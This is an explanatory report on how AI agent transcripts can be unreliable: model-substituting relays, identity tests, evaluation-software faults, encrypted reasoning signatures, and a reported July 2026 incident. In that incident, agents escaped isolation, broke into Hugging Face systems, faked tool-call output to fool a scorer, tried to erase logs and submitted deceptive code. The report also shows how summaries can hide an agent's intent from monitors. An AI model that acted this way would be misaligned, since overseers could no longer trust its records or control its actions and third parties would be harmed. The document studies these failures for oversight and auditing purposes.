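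Without the provider's copy, an investigator has to rely on circumstantial evidence. The harness's settings at the time of the run can rule out a relay if they point directly to the provider. Retesting a suspected relay is useful if it misbehaves, but a clean result is weak evidence because some relays alter responses only after 50 requests or only for a particular kind of project. Billing records may help in some cases. Luo and colleagues note that a relay needs an extra model request to have the model rewrite the prose around an altered call, which roughly doubles the tokens used in that turn. The provider's token count is the one to check, because the relay can change the usage figures it passes to the harness.

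## Evaluation results credited to the wrong model or cause

A relay can send a request to a different model from the one the customer chose and return the answer under the chosen model's name. The transcript is then wrong even if the relay doesn't alter the response. A developer gets poor service as a result, and a researcher may publish a claim about a model that never produced the data.

### Research run through unofficial endpoints

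Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in AI research in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They define a shadow API as a service that sells access to well-known models through its own accounts, gets around the providers' regional restrictions and doesn't publish where it sends requests. The definition excludes relays such as OpenRouter, which disclose their routing.

The team started with papers from ICLR 2024 and ACL 2024 that had public code. These included 92 projects that called language models over the internet, 21 of which used a shadow API. The team then searched GitHub for the addresses of these APIs and repeated the search with each new address it found. In total, it found 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 have since closed.

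Between September and December 2025, the team tested eight models on each of three popular services and sent the same questions to the official interfaces. The largest difference came on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's interface and about 37% through each of the three services, a gap of up to 47.21 percentage points. On a mathematics competition, Gemini-2.5-pro scored 40 points lower through one service than through the official interface. Another service's scores on mathematics and science averaged only 2.64 points below those from the official interfaces.

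The team checked the models' identities with LLMmap, which sends a model a fixed set of questions and finds the closest match in a library of known models. It matched 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) to the wrong model. GPT-5 at two services most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In a trial where the team knew which model was answering, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the cases with no substitution. At that rate, false alarms would explain about one of the 11 mismatches, but the trial covered only three kinds of substitution.

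Four of the eleven mismatches pointed to a newer or larger model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. Saving money is an unlikely motive for such a substitution, but a paper that credited the results to GPT-5-mini would still be wrong.

The 47-point gap appeared with Gemini-2.5-flash, which passed the identity check at all three services. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the right model with its reasoning switched off or cut short. A paper that used one of these endpoints could name the right model and still report results that Google's own interface would not reproduce.

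### What the audit means for the papers

The audit casts doubt on the 187 papers but refutes none of them, because the team did not repeat any paper's experiments. The team also did not test 14 of the 17 services. Many of the papers used data collected well before the tests, and a service may have changed its routing in between.

How much crediting the wrong model undermines a paper depends on what the paper claims. A claim that a named model scores 60% on a test is supported only if that model gave the answers. A comparison of two prompting methods is less affected if the same model answered for both, although the finding then applies to an unknown model.

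Safety results can be wrong in either direction. One attack hides a harmful request by reversing its letters. Against Gemini-2.5-flash, its average harmfulness score was 0.90 through the official interface and about 0.67 through the three services, so a study that used the services would understate the risk. With a different attack on GPT-5-mini, the score was 0.02 through the official interface and 0.04 through one service. Price did not predict the loss of accuracy across the 24 endpoints, so choosing an expensive service would not have helped.

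### Testing a model's identity from its answers

An outsider can't see which model a relay calls but can compare its answers with those from the official interface. In a two-sample test, the tester collects answers to the same prompts from both. The null hypothesis is that the two sets of answers come from the same distribution. The tester measures how much the sets differ, then shuffles the labels "official" and "relay" many times to find how often a difference at least that large arises by chance. If it arises less than 5% of the time, the tester usually rejects the null hypothesis.

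A rejection of equality in a two-sample test is evidence that the relay's answers differ from the official ones on those prompts and settings. A hidden instruction, a refusal filter or a different reasoning setting could have the same effect, so a rejection doesn't identify another model or show intent. Failing to reject doesn't prove that the models are the same, because the sample may be too small or the two models may answer those prompts alike. Zhang and colleagues' tests rejected equality in 40 of 66 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about three. In the trial with known models, the same method missed 18.67% of substitutions.

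Rank tests need a local copy of the claimed model. The tester uses the copy to generate, say, 99 answers to a prompt, scores those answers and the relay's with it, and notes where the relay's answer ranks among the 100. If the relay uses the same model with the same settings, every rank is equally likely, so over many prompts the ranks should spread evenly. Wu and colleagues point out that the relay doesn't have to reveal any probabilities, but the tester must be able to score text with the claimed model. Outsiders therefore can't use rank tests, or checks that rerun the model, when the provider keeps the model's weights private.

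A third approach uses questions near the limit of the claimed model's knowledge, which it can answer but cheaper models usually can't. The null hypothesis is only that the relay and the official interface answer correctly at the same rate. This is a weaker test than comparing whole distributions, but it works through any public interface.

### How much substitution the test can detect

Wu and colleagues built a test of this kind for two target models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They asked both targets and three cheaper models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-4.5-Flash) 96 questions, three times each. A question qualified for a target if that model was right at least twice and at least two of the cheaper models each failed at least twice. For each target, they kept 25 questions and asked each one five times through the relay and five times through the official interface, for 125 answers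 from each source.

The test subtracts relay accuracy from official accuracy and uses Fisher's exact test to judge whether chance could explain the gap. A statistically significant gap of more than 20 points counts as a "confirmed" inconsistency, and a smaller or less certain one can count as "suspected". "Confirmed" refers to the size of the gap and does not mean that anyone has confirmed a substitution.

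To find out what the test could detect, the team mixed stored official answers with answers from the cheaper models. It simulated 1,000 relays for each combination. The table gives the percentage of simulated relays that the test flagged.

| Claimed model | Model mixed in | 10% replaced | 25% replaced | 50% replaced | 100% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
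| Claude Opus 5 | GLM-4.5-Flash | 94.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Luna | 2.1 | 54.2 | 99.5 | 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GLM-4.5-Flash | 53.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 0.0 | 4.0 | 77.7 | 100 |

The last row shows why partial substitution by a similar model is hard to catch. If a relay replaces a fraction r of its answers, the expected gap is

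r × (accuracy of the claimed model − accuracy of the substitute).

When Luna gave every answer, the gap exceeded 20 points in only 12.9% of the simulations. Replacing a quarter of the answers should therefore produce a gap of about 5 points or less (roughly six answers out of 125). Chance often produces a difference that small, and the test flagged only 4% of these relays. Luna is hard to detect partly because its knowledge extends later than Astra's, so questions about recent events don't separate the two.

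The true detection rates may be lower, because the stored answers from the cheaper models were also used to select the questions. When nothing was replaced, the test flagged none of the 1,000 simulated relays for either target, but this control used only two collections of official answers.

Partial substitution is a particular problem for agent transcripts. If a relay substitutes another model on each request independently with probability r, the chance that a run of n requests contains at least one substituted turn is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. For a run of 20 requests with a quarter of requests substituted, that chance is 99.7%. Nearly every transcript would mix turns from two models under one name, and if the models were Astra and Luna, the test would usually miss it.

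### Twenty relays and a retest

Wu and colleagues then tested 20 relays in October 2026. Ten charged less than the official price, nine charged about the same and one charged more. The first round flagged seven of the ten cheap relays for at least one model, and two of the other ten. If price made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time (p = 0.07), which is above the usual 5% threshold. A stricter count gave seven against one (p = 0.02), but the team added it after the main comparison had missed the threshold. The relays were not a random sample, and the team had enlarged it after a pilot with cheap relays.

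The worst result was for a cheap relay offering Claude Opus 5, which answered 40.9% of the questions correctly, while the official interface answered all of them correctly. Other flags had plausible innocent explanations. One relay's answers mentioned disabled tools, as if the relay had wrapped each request in a coding program's instructions. Another relay was no longer flagged when the team left refusals out of the count.

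The team retested 35 of the 36 relay-model pairs after 11 to 18 days. Nine pairs were flagged in both rounds, 19 in neither, five only in the first, and two only in the second. Three of the five pairs flagged only in the first round had been flagged for gaps of less than 9 points, which ordinary variation might explain.

One change was too large for that. At a relay charging the official price, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from slightly above the official score to 24.8 points below it. In the second round, the relay returned some answers claiming that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, and other, correct answers to the same question. It may have been sending some requests to an older model. A check at the start of a study would not have caught this, and Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating a few test questions every day or every few thousand requests.

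### Tool calls and tokens that don't match the request

In the first round, four relays returned a total of 30 tool calls in response to requests that forbade them. One relay accounted for 24. A fifth relay returned two web searches although the request offered no tools. The official interfaces returned no tool calls, and neither did any relay in the second round. The researchers did not execute any of the calls.

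In a transcript, a forbidden call looks like a model disobeying its instructions. The relay might instead have added the call, dropped the restriction before forwarding the request, or made a mistake converting between two formats. The measurements can't show which of these happened.

Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official interface for identical requests. One question counted as 36 tokens on the official interface and 4,416 at two of the relays. A fixed surplus like this could come from a hidden system prompt or from inflated accounting. Customers can pay for the extra tokens in either case. One relay, where the team could check the account balance, charged for them.

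If the hidden prompts are real, they could explain some of the lost accuracy without any change of model. All five relays had a flag for at least one model in both rounds. In an early pilot, removing a single instruction to refuse unknown questions coincided with a rise in Claude Opus 5's score from 6 to 20 out of 40. An evaluator's log would not contain the relay's additions, so a reader would attribute the lower score to the model.

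### When a failed task is not a lack of ability

Evaluators can also test the right model and still misjudge why it failed. The UK AI Security Institute's full account of its 6,390 transcripts describes a model, labelled B4, that refused repeatedly in about 30% of its attempts. Each of those attempts ran to about 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages were versions of the same apology. B4 usually submitted the apology through the answer tool, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The score counted these refusals as failures to solve the task, so it gave little information about B4's hacking skills.

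The AI Security Institute's short summary attributes the 10% refusal rate and the policy warnings to different agents. The full account, which is more detailed and the better source, attributes both to one model, B5.

The harness contributed to some failures. Whenever a model replied without a tool call, the harness inserted a user message telling it to continue. Three models made tool calls in fewer than 75% of their turns and received many of these messages, which used up their token budgets and filled their context. Some models ended with long farewells. A reader might see only a model rambling and giving up, and miss that the harness kept sending it the same prompt. The institute thinks different wording might have raised the rate of tool calls, but did not test this. It mostly found refusals by the models themselves, so its review is weak evidence that harness faults are common.

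### Faults in the evaluation software

Inspect, the institute's evaluation framework, provides clearer examples. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) lists several faults that its developers fixed in October:

- When an evaluation sent requests to different Hugging Face models at the same time, Inspect could run them all with the first request's model and settings. One model's answers could then appear under another's name with no relay involved.
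- With a reasoning setting turned on, Inspect did not enforce a ban on tool calls for Claude 4.6 and later models. A forbidden call in the log could therefore be the harness's fault, even on a direct connection to Anthropic.
- A hint about how to call tools made Gemini models repeat their calls in a loop when Inspect reached them through LiteLLM.
- Logged inputs and outputs could change if an agent later edited a message, so the log no longer held what the model had received or written.

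The change log does not list the results that these faults affected. Each fault could have led a careful reader to a false conclusion about a model.

### What log reviewers check

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) describes current practice at the institute, its US counterpart and several research groups. Reviewers define a question, assemble the logs and read some by hand before running automatic scanners over the rest. The guide suggests reading runs that hit a limit or had tool errors, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. It also advises resolving problems in the environment, such as missing tools, before judging a model's ability.

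In the guide's worked example, agents scored unexpectedly low on a set of hacking tasks. The team read the transcripts and found refusals, so it searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry". The search found a few cases but missed refusals that were worded differently, and the team concluded that it needed a better scanner.

In this example, the team removed incomplete runs before the analysis, which may have discarded runs that a harness fault cut short. Its keyword scanner also selected messages by the label "assistant", so it would count an apologetic error notice that a harness wrote under that label as a refusal by the model.

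### What an evaluation log marks

Inspect's logs contain some of the information needed to avoid that mistake. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.model*, a reference page for programmers, describes a "source" field on each message with three possible values: "input", "generate" and "operator". A scanner could use this field to select only generated messages. But the field can be empty, and no value is specific to text the harness wrote. The field also applies to a whole message, so it can't separate a prefill from the model's continuation.

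Inspect also records each model call as an event, separately from the conversation. If an evaluation uses a filter that replaces a model's reply before the agent receives it, the event keeps the original reply while the conversation continues with the replacement, so a reader can compare the two. If a filter supplies a reply without calling the model, the log has no such event for that turn. Since late October 2026, the log has also recorded where each call was made, so a reader can distinguish the agent's own turns from those of, for example, a model playing the user.

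Changes to tool calls are easier to trace in Inspect than in Claude Code's session files. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.event*, an approval event can hold both the model's original call and the approver's replacement. Separate sandbox events hold the commands that ran.

The log can also help with relays, because the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.log* includes a field for any address that replaced the model's usual one. By default, however, Inspect keeps the raw requests and responses only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that failed. An evaluator who may later need to compare them with the provider's records has to turn on full logging before the run. Inspect now logs the provider's request and response identifiers whether or not full logging is on, which would help the evaluator find the right records.

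When someone uses Inspect to edit a log's tags or mark a run as invalid, the log records the time and can include the person's name and reason. The log has no signature field, so someone can edit the file directly without leaving a trace.

OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, labels the source of each action as agent, user or environment, and stores the ID of the model response the action came from. The label "agent" covers both the model and its harness, but an investigator can use the ID to look for the model's response.

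## The Hugging Face incident: investigators with partly falsified transcripts

In the cases covered so far, something other than the model put false text or the wrong model's name into the record. But in July 2026, agents at OpenAI falsified parts of their own transcripts. The models had written the text attributed to them, but some of the commands in it were not the ones that ran.

### The incident

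OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string, the flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but they found ways to exchange messages through an internal server for software packages and to reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that many of the tasks were impossible to solve as intended, and that within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without using the flaw. The agents believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for this, although OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI, the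 agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack, which it disclosed two days later.

### What the investigators had

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Nearly all the evidence dated from July 7 or later. The investigation did not cover the message boards that agents had used during training since May, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response.

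The evidence consisted mainly of about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' raw reasoning, and a copy of the agents' main message board. The board's roughly 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, made up over 70,000 messages and files.

On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, the investigators took a random sample of board messages and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. Most messages had no match. OpenAI repeated the test and estimated that the transcripts provided so far covered only about 30% of the activity. It then supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for the board's address. The investigators already had some of these.

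The investigators did not learn that agents had falsified tool calls until their third visit, when they had this larger set of transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed this. If the rate was the same in the first 285 or so transcripts, about 21 of them contained false tool calls.

### Commands the model wrote that did not run

At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain clear evidence that an agent caused a recorded tool call to differ from what ran. In one, the recorded command should have printed REAL and then paused, but the result came back immediately and contained only SPOOFTEST, the output of a different command. All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests like this one and were easy to recognise.

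The model wrote the recorded command, but that command did not run. If OpenAI had signed every model response, the signatures would still have verified in all 96 transcripts, and so would a hash chain over each file. The failure was in execution fidelity, which a signature on the model's output can't establish because it doesn't cover what happens after the harness receives that output.

The July transcripts named the right author but recorded a different command from the one that ran. A dishonest relay causes the opposite error, in which the transcript contains the command that ran but names the wrong author. The provider's stored response would not have exposed the substitution in July, because it would have matched the transcript. It would not have cleared the model either, since the agent was also responsible for the substitute command.

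The rest of the model's text revealed the falsification. An agent had to prepare the substitution through steps that appeared in its own transcript, and it could see only the output that the transcript included. Agents also discussed the tests openly in their reasoning. After the SPOOFTEST result, for example, the agent noted that the command had not returned its real output. A signature would have protected this evidence from later editing, but someone would still have had to read and understand the evidence.

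The investigators searched for agents that tried to manipulate their own reasoning to fool the scorer, and found none. They don't know why the agents didn't try this, since a scorer with the full transcript could have read the reasoning too. A model that planned a substitution without writing the plan down would leave much less evidence.

Some agents also edited or deleted log files within their reach to erase entries they had already made. They had seen a flag and thought the scorer would penalize them for it. These edits did not affect the investigators' transcripts, which OpenAI's systems recorded separately. However, separate recording could not correct a tool result that was already false when it arrived. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, later advised treating transcripts as untrusted input and the systems that record them as security-critical infrastructure,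 which is one reason to keep records outside the agent's reach.

### Why 96 is a minimum

The investigators think the true number is somewhat higher. Their automated search missed several cases they already knew about, including one by the agent that had started the message board. The falsification was often complicated and hard for the searching model to follow, and many transcripts were missing some of the agent's activity.

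Many more agents expressed interest in falsifying their transcripts than were proven to have succeeded. At least 20% clearly expressed interest, and an earlier, looser count that included other tampering with the scorer came to about 50%. The investigators believe the 20% figure is too low.

A sufficiently thorough falsification might leave no trace in the transcript. Wijk and colleagues doubt that this happened because they would expect to see intermediate cases between crude tests and perfect concealment. Their argument is reasonable for these agents, which developed their techniques in steps and shared them on the board. But it relies on searches that missed known cases, and the investigators did not look thoroughly for board messages announcing a more ambitious success.

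The 7% applies to a set of transcripts that came mostly from agents that had used the board, where the falsification techniques were available. It is therefore not a rate for all of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI started in its test, or for AI agents in general.

### What a sample of 30 would reveal

Ninety-six out of 1,300 is 7.4%. If a reviewer picks 30 transcripts at random, the chance that at least one is among the altered ones is

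1 − (1 − 0.074)³⁰ ≈ 0.90.

A sample of 30 transcripts would contain about two altered ones on average. The chance that the reviewer notices an altered transcript is lower than the chance that the sample contains one. If the reviewer recognises each altered transcript with probability d, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.074d)³⁰, where 0.074 is the proportion of transcripts that were altered.

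| Share of altered transcripts the reviewer recognises | Chance of finding at least one in a sample of 30 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 50% | 68% |
| 37% | 57% |
| 10% | 20% |

The 37% is the share that a majority vote of human readers caught in Dai and colleagues' test. That test used a different kind of alteration, so the row is only an illustration. The last row may be closer for a reviewer who reads only excerpts, since a transcript could be millions of tokens long and contain a single false result. In that row, four out of five reviews would find nothing, and the reviewer might wrongly conclude that the whole set was sound.

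The investigators' own first checks were about this size. On the first visit, they had an analysis agent look through 10 to 30 random transcripts for several kinds of behavior, including attempts to deceive people or automated checks. They learned of the false tool calls only two weeks later.

### Gaps in the record

To measure completeness, the investigators repeated their tracing test on the final set of transcripts. An analysis agent searched for the actions that had posted 100 random board messages. It found the exact action for 93 of them and linked six more to an agent in the set without finding the action. The investigators concluded that agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of it. With a sample of only 100, 93 matches are compatible with a true share from about 86% to 97%. The test also measures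 only activity that left a message on the board.

Part of the loss came from resets of the agents' working environments, which wiped the most recent part of a transcript. Some agents tried to cause a reset to remove evidence that they had seen a flag. The investigators found no sign that any of them succeeded, but a successful attempt could have deleted its own traces, so they relied instead on the agents' long history of failed attempts.

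Agents could have altered the board itself before OpenAI copied it on July 20, because they had already gained administrator access to the server. The investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw one succeed, and they think it unlikely that the copy was materially altered.

Names on the board were unreliable as well, because any agent could post under any name. On July 13 one agent accidentally impersonated another, and some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 of them had published keys and sent 429 signed messages, less than 1% of the board's messages. A signature connected a message to whoever held the key, but not to a particular transcript. At least one agent also seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Matching messages to the tool calls that had posted them worked better, and it convinced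 the investigators that a name usually belonged to one agent.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The investigators took times from tool results that contained the current time and estimated the rest. When they hid known times and tried to predict them, the median error was 12 seconds, though the largest was about nine hours. The method relies on tool results, some of which agents had falsified. OpenAI provided the correct times for 20 actions as a check, and the reconstructed times were all within a few minutes of them. The reconstruction is therefore probably good enough to establish the order of major events, but not to decide which of two agents acted first when their actions were close together in time.

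### An analyst that had taken part

Most of the transcripts were far too long for people to read in full. Reading a million tokens at 300 a minute would take about 56 hours, and many transcripts had several million. The investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. These agents produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked selected passages by hand but had to trust much of the rest.

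About 5% of the agents involved in the attack had also run on Sol. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out deliberate deception by their analysis agents, although they did not notice any specific lies. They did find ordinary mistakes. One analysis agent omitted a large amount of data from a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

They also found that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent was asked to review the first one's account and suggested that the account might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change.

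This bias affects some findings more than others. The count of agents that took part in the attack would change little if Sol misread a few transcripts. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is less reliable, because it depends on Sol recognising deception and describing it plainly. The search that found the 96 altered transcripts also used Sol, although the known errors in that search made the count too low.

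The investigators could not query the research model, which powered about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers had no access either. The investigators therefore could not test explanations by changing the conditions. For example, they could not tell agents that nobody would check their transcripts and see whether they still falsified tool calls.

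### OpenAI's control over the report

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, except for a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. A private version contained more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. The investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. Readers can therefore tell the models' words from the investigators', but can't check the paraphrases against the originals. The investigators state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions they point out.

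The investigators also depended on OpenAI for the transcripts. OpenAI told them that the files were unredacted, and they noticed nothing to suggest otherwise.

Critics argued that work done on these terms should not be called independent. OpenAI chose the period, controlled access and could edit the result, and the investigators' access to future incidents depends on the company's goodwill. Some critics wanted investigators to have the same kind of access as official investigators after a transport accident, required by law if necessary. Others criticized the small team, the narrow period and the use of Sol to examine an attack in which it had taken part.

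Wijk and colleagues concede some of this. They knew their report might discourage AI companies from inviting outside investigators, and they say this influenced their decisions during drafting and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions. They took no payment, although they used free model access worth about $400,000. OpenAI invited them back twice to address gaps they had identified, and the second return led to the discovery of the false tool calls.

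The investigators published a finding about falsified transcripts that is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own account. This suggests that OpenAI did not dictate their conclusions, but it doesn't show that the report is complete. The investigators could not examine the days after July 13, when agents gained much more control over OpenAI's infrastructure and so had more opportunity to alter records.

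### OpenAI's account

OpenAI published its report on the same day, and the investigators had not seen it beforehand. The report covers a longer period, including an alert on June 27 that led staff to an ExploitGym run using the package server as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not have to be stopped.

The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find or steal solutions. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the investigators' reply that the agents could already produce the flag for any task and put nearly all their effort into convincing the scorer that they had obtained it legitimately. An analysis agent classified 100 agents that had joined during the busiest hour and judged that about 60% were mainly trying to understand the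 scorer, while about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, so the stronger argument is that the agents could already produce the flags.

Forlini also points out that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt. The investigators describe it only in general terms, as telling agents to use the specified flaw and claiming that other approaches would fail. They attribute the agents' belief in a transcript check to the ExploitGym paper, which the agents had read. Without the prompt, outsiders can't judge how much its wording contributed to that belief.

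OpenAI acknowledges that models tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and logs, but says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The investigators found altered tool results in the transcripts OpenAI had given them.

Both statements could be true if OpenAI meant only that no agent changed a log after the system wrote it. The log would then be an intact record of a false result. Both could also be true if the graders and monitors read different logs from the ones the investigators received. That seems less likely, because the investigators guessed that a model checking for cheating would have read transcripts like theirs. If OpenAI's monitors read such transcripts, a false tool result could mislead them even though nobody had edited the log.

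## Signed reasoning in the Anthropic, Google and OpenAI interfaces

OpenAI gave the investigators of the July incident its agents' raw reasoning. Customers who run agents through a provider's public interface normally get encrypted reasoning, sometimes with a readable summary. The encryption also prevents customers from altering the reasoning undetected, and it is the closest thing to signed model output that the large providers now offer.

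### Why the caller holds the model's reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it needs them again when it continues after a tool call. Because the model keeps no memory between requests, either the provider stores the reasoning or the harness sends it back.

Some customers don't allow the provider to store anything, and some harnesses manage the history themselves. If the reasoning were sent back to the provider as plain text, the customer or harness could rewrite it first. A harness could add "the user has already approved deleting this folder", and the model might treat this as its own earlier conclusion. In Wang and colleagues' tests, models often failed to recognise reasoning that wasn't their own unless the question was well chosen.

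Providers also want to prevent distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Raw reasoning is especially useful for this. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) explains in *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* that encryption lets the caller carry the reasoning without being able to read or change it.

### Anthropic's thinking blocks

Claude's reasoning arrives in thinking blocks, each with a field called "signature". According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, this field contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the server uses to verify that Claude generated the block. During a series of tool calls, the caller must return the blocks unchanged. The server then decrypts the field and gives Claude the original reasoning. If a block came without readable text, the server ignores any text the caller adds, so invented thoughts written there change the saved transcript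 but not what Claude reads.

Newer models add a prefix check. Anthropic's developer page *Preserved thinking* explains that each block is valid only with the system prompt, tool descriptions and messages that came before it. If any of these has changed, the request can fail with an error, or the caller can choose to have the server drop the affected blocks. The server also drops blocks that the current model can't read, and lists them in its response without returning an error.

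Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking* gives distillation as the reason for the check. A user could get Claude to print its hidden reasoning by editing the conversation before a block. The check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 and, on four other models, to accounts created since August 31, 2026.

The check would not have caught the relay in the invented example of the deleted build folder. Claude's first thinking block came before the command, so replacing the command leaves everything before that block unchanged. When Claude reasons again, the false command is already in the history, so the new block is valid only with the false version, and restoring the true command would cause the error.

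An error is also weak evidence of tampering, because harnesses may edit the history for ordinary reasons, such as summarising old messages or changing the available tools. A caller can avoid the error by deleting every thinking block after the edit. Anthropic recommends this to customers who need to remove secrets from a conversation.

### Google's thought signatures

Google attaches its signatures to parts of the reply, including tool calls. Google's *Thought signatures* describes them as encrypted representations of the model's thinking. With Gemini 3 models, the first tool call in each reply has a signature, but other calls made at the same time don't. A request that leaves out this signature fails, though the server checks only back to the last ordinary user message. A text answer can also have a signature, but the caller may omit it.

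Google does not state that the signature covers the tool's name or arguments. In one of its examples, the model's call has an argument named "location", and the caller sends the call back with that argument renamed "city" and the same signature. This is probably a mistake in the documentation, so it doesn't show that the server would accept the change.

Callers can also skip validation by using one of two dummy values that Google publishes for tool calls its interface did not generate, such as calls from another company's model. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* describes this as a last resort because it makes the model perform worse. An investigator who has the outgoing request can use the dummy value to identify the call as one the caller supplied.

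### OpenAI's reasoning items

OpenAI can store the conversation, in which case the caller sends only an identifier. If the caller turns storage off, each reasoning item contains encrypted reasoning for the caller to send back.

The server removes a reasoning item when the conversation moves to a different model family, a less capable model or another organisation. From GPT-6.2 on, it also removes an item if the caller has inserted or edited anything before it, or has changed the end-user identifier. The request still succeeds, and the response can include the reason for the removal. Deleting whole items does not count as an edit, so a caller could remove an earlier tool call and its result, and the later reasoning would still pass the check.

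The table compares the documented effects of four changes to the history.

| Change by the caller | Anthropic, with the prefix check | Google, Gemini 3 | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits an earlier tool result | Error, or later reasoning dropped | No check described | Later reasoning removed |
| Deletes an earlier exchange | Error, or later reasoning dropped | No check described | Later reasoning kept |
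| Edits the latest visible answer | No check described | No check described | No check described |
| Adds another model's tool call at the end | Allowed | Allowed with a dummy value | Earlier reasoning kept |

### Continuity for the provider, not proof for others

All three designs let the provider recognise reasoning it produced earlier. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of ways to govern AI systems while they are in use, calls this provider-authenticated continuity and distinguishes it from provenance that a third party can verify.

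Green found no digital signature in Anthropic's field, despite its name. Both Anthropic's and OpenAI's blocks looked like authenticated encryption, which hides a text and detects changes to it. Any change to the encrypted data produced an error. As with a message authentication code, anyone who can check such a block can also make one, so even an outsider with the key couldn't rule out that the provider had made the block later.

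An investigator without the key must ask the provider, for example by resending the saved conversation to see whether the server rejects or drops any reasoning. OpenRouter suggests logging dropped blocks to audit edits to a transcript. On a Claude model with the prefix check, if the server keeps all the reasoning, that would mean the history before the last thinking block matches what Anthropic received when Claude wrote that block. A mismatch could reveal a relay that altered a command on its way to the harness and restored the original in later requests.

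This test needs the exact system prompt, tool descriptions and messages, but a Claude Code session file doesn't contain the complete request. On some models, it also needs the original account or one linked to it. A relay that spreads requests over several provider accounts can break that link even if its operator is honest. In February 2026, follow-up requests through LiteLLM failed when they carried OpenAI's encrypted items to a different key's account or region (Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff, 2026, *Incident Report*).

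A genuine block can also appear in a conversation other than the one it was written in. In May 2026, Green copied unmodified blocks into other sessions and accounts, and both providers' servers accepted them. In one test, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number. Green moved the encrypted block to a new session on another account, and the model produced the number there unprompted. At that time, a valid block established that one of the provider's models had written the reasoning, but not that it had done so in that conversation. The newer checks on prefixes and accounts address this on the models that have them.

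### What an overseer reads

The readable reasoning in a transcript is often not the text that the encryption protects. According to Anthropic, the text in a thinking block is a summary written by a different model from the one the customer called, and no setting returns the original. Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning, but Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes summaries for the Claude 4 models that followed. The newest models omit even the summary unless the caller requests it. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes finding a 600-character signature and no reasoning text in saved session logs. OpenAI also provides summaries only on request and never provides the raw reasoning.

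When another model summarizes Claude's reasoning, the summary is inserted text, and Claude doesn't receive it on later requests. The signature authenticates the hidden original, not the accuracy of the summary. Suppose Claude reasons that it can't repair a test and will delete it to make the run pass, and the summary reads "removing an outdated test". The signature would be valid and nobody would have edited the transcript, but an overseer would misunderstand Claude's intentions. Customers can't measure how often summaries are misleading, because they have no originals to compare them with.

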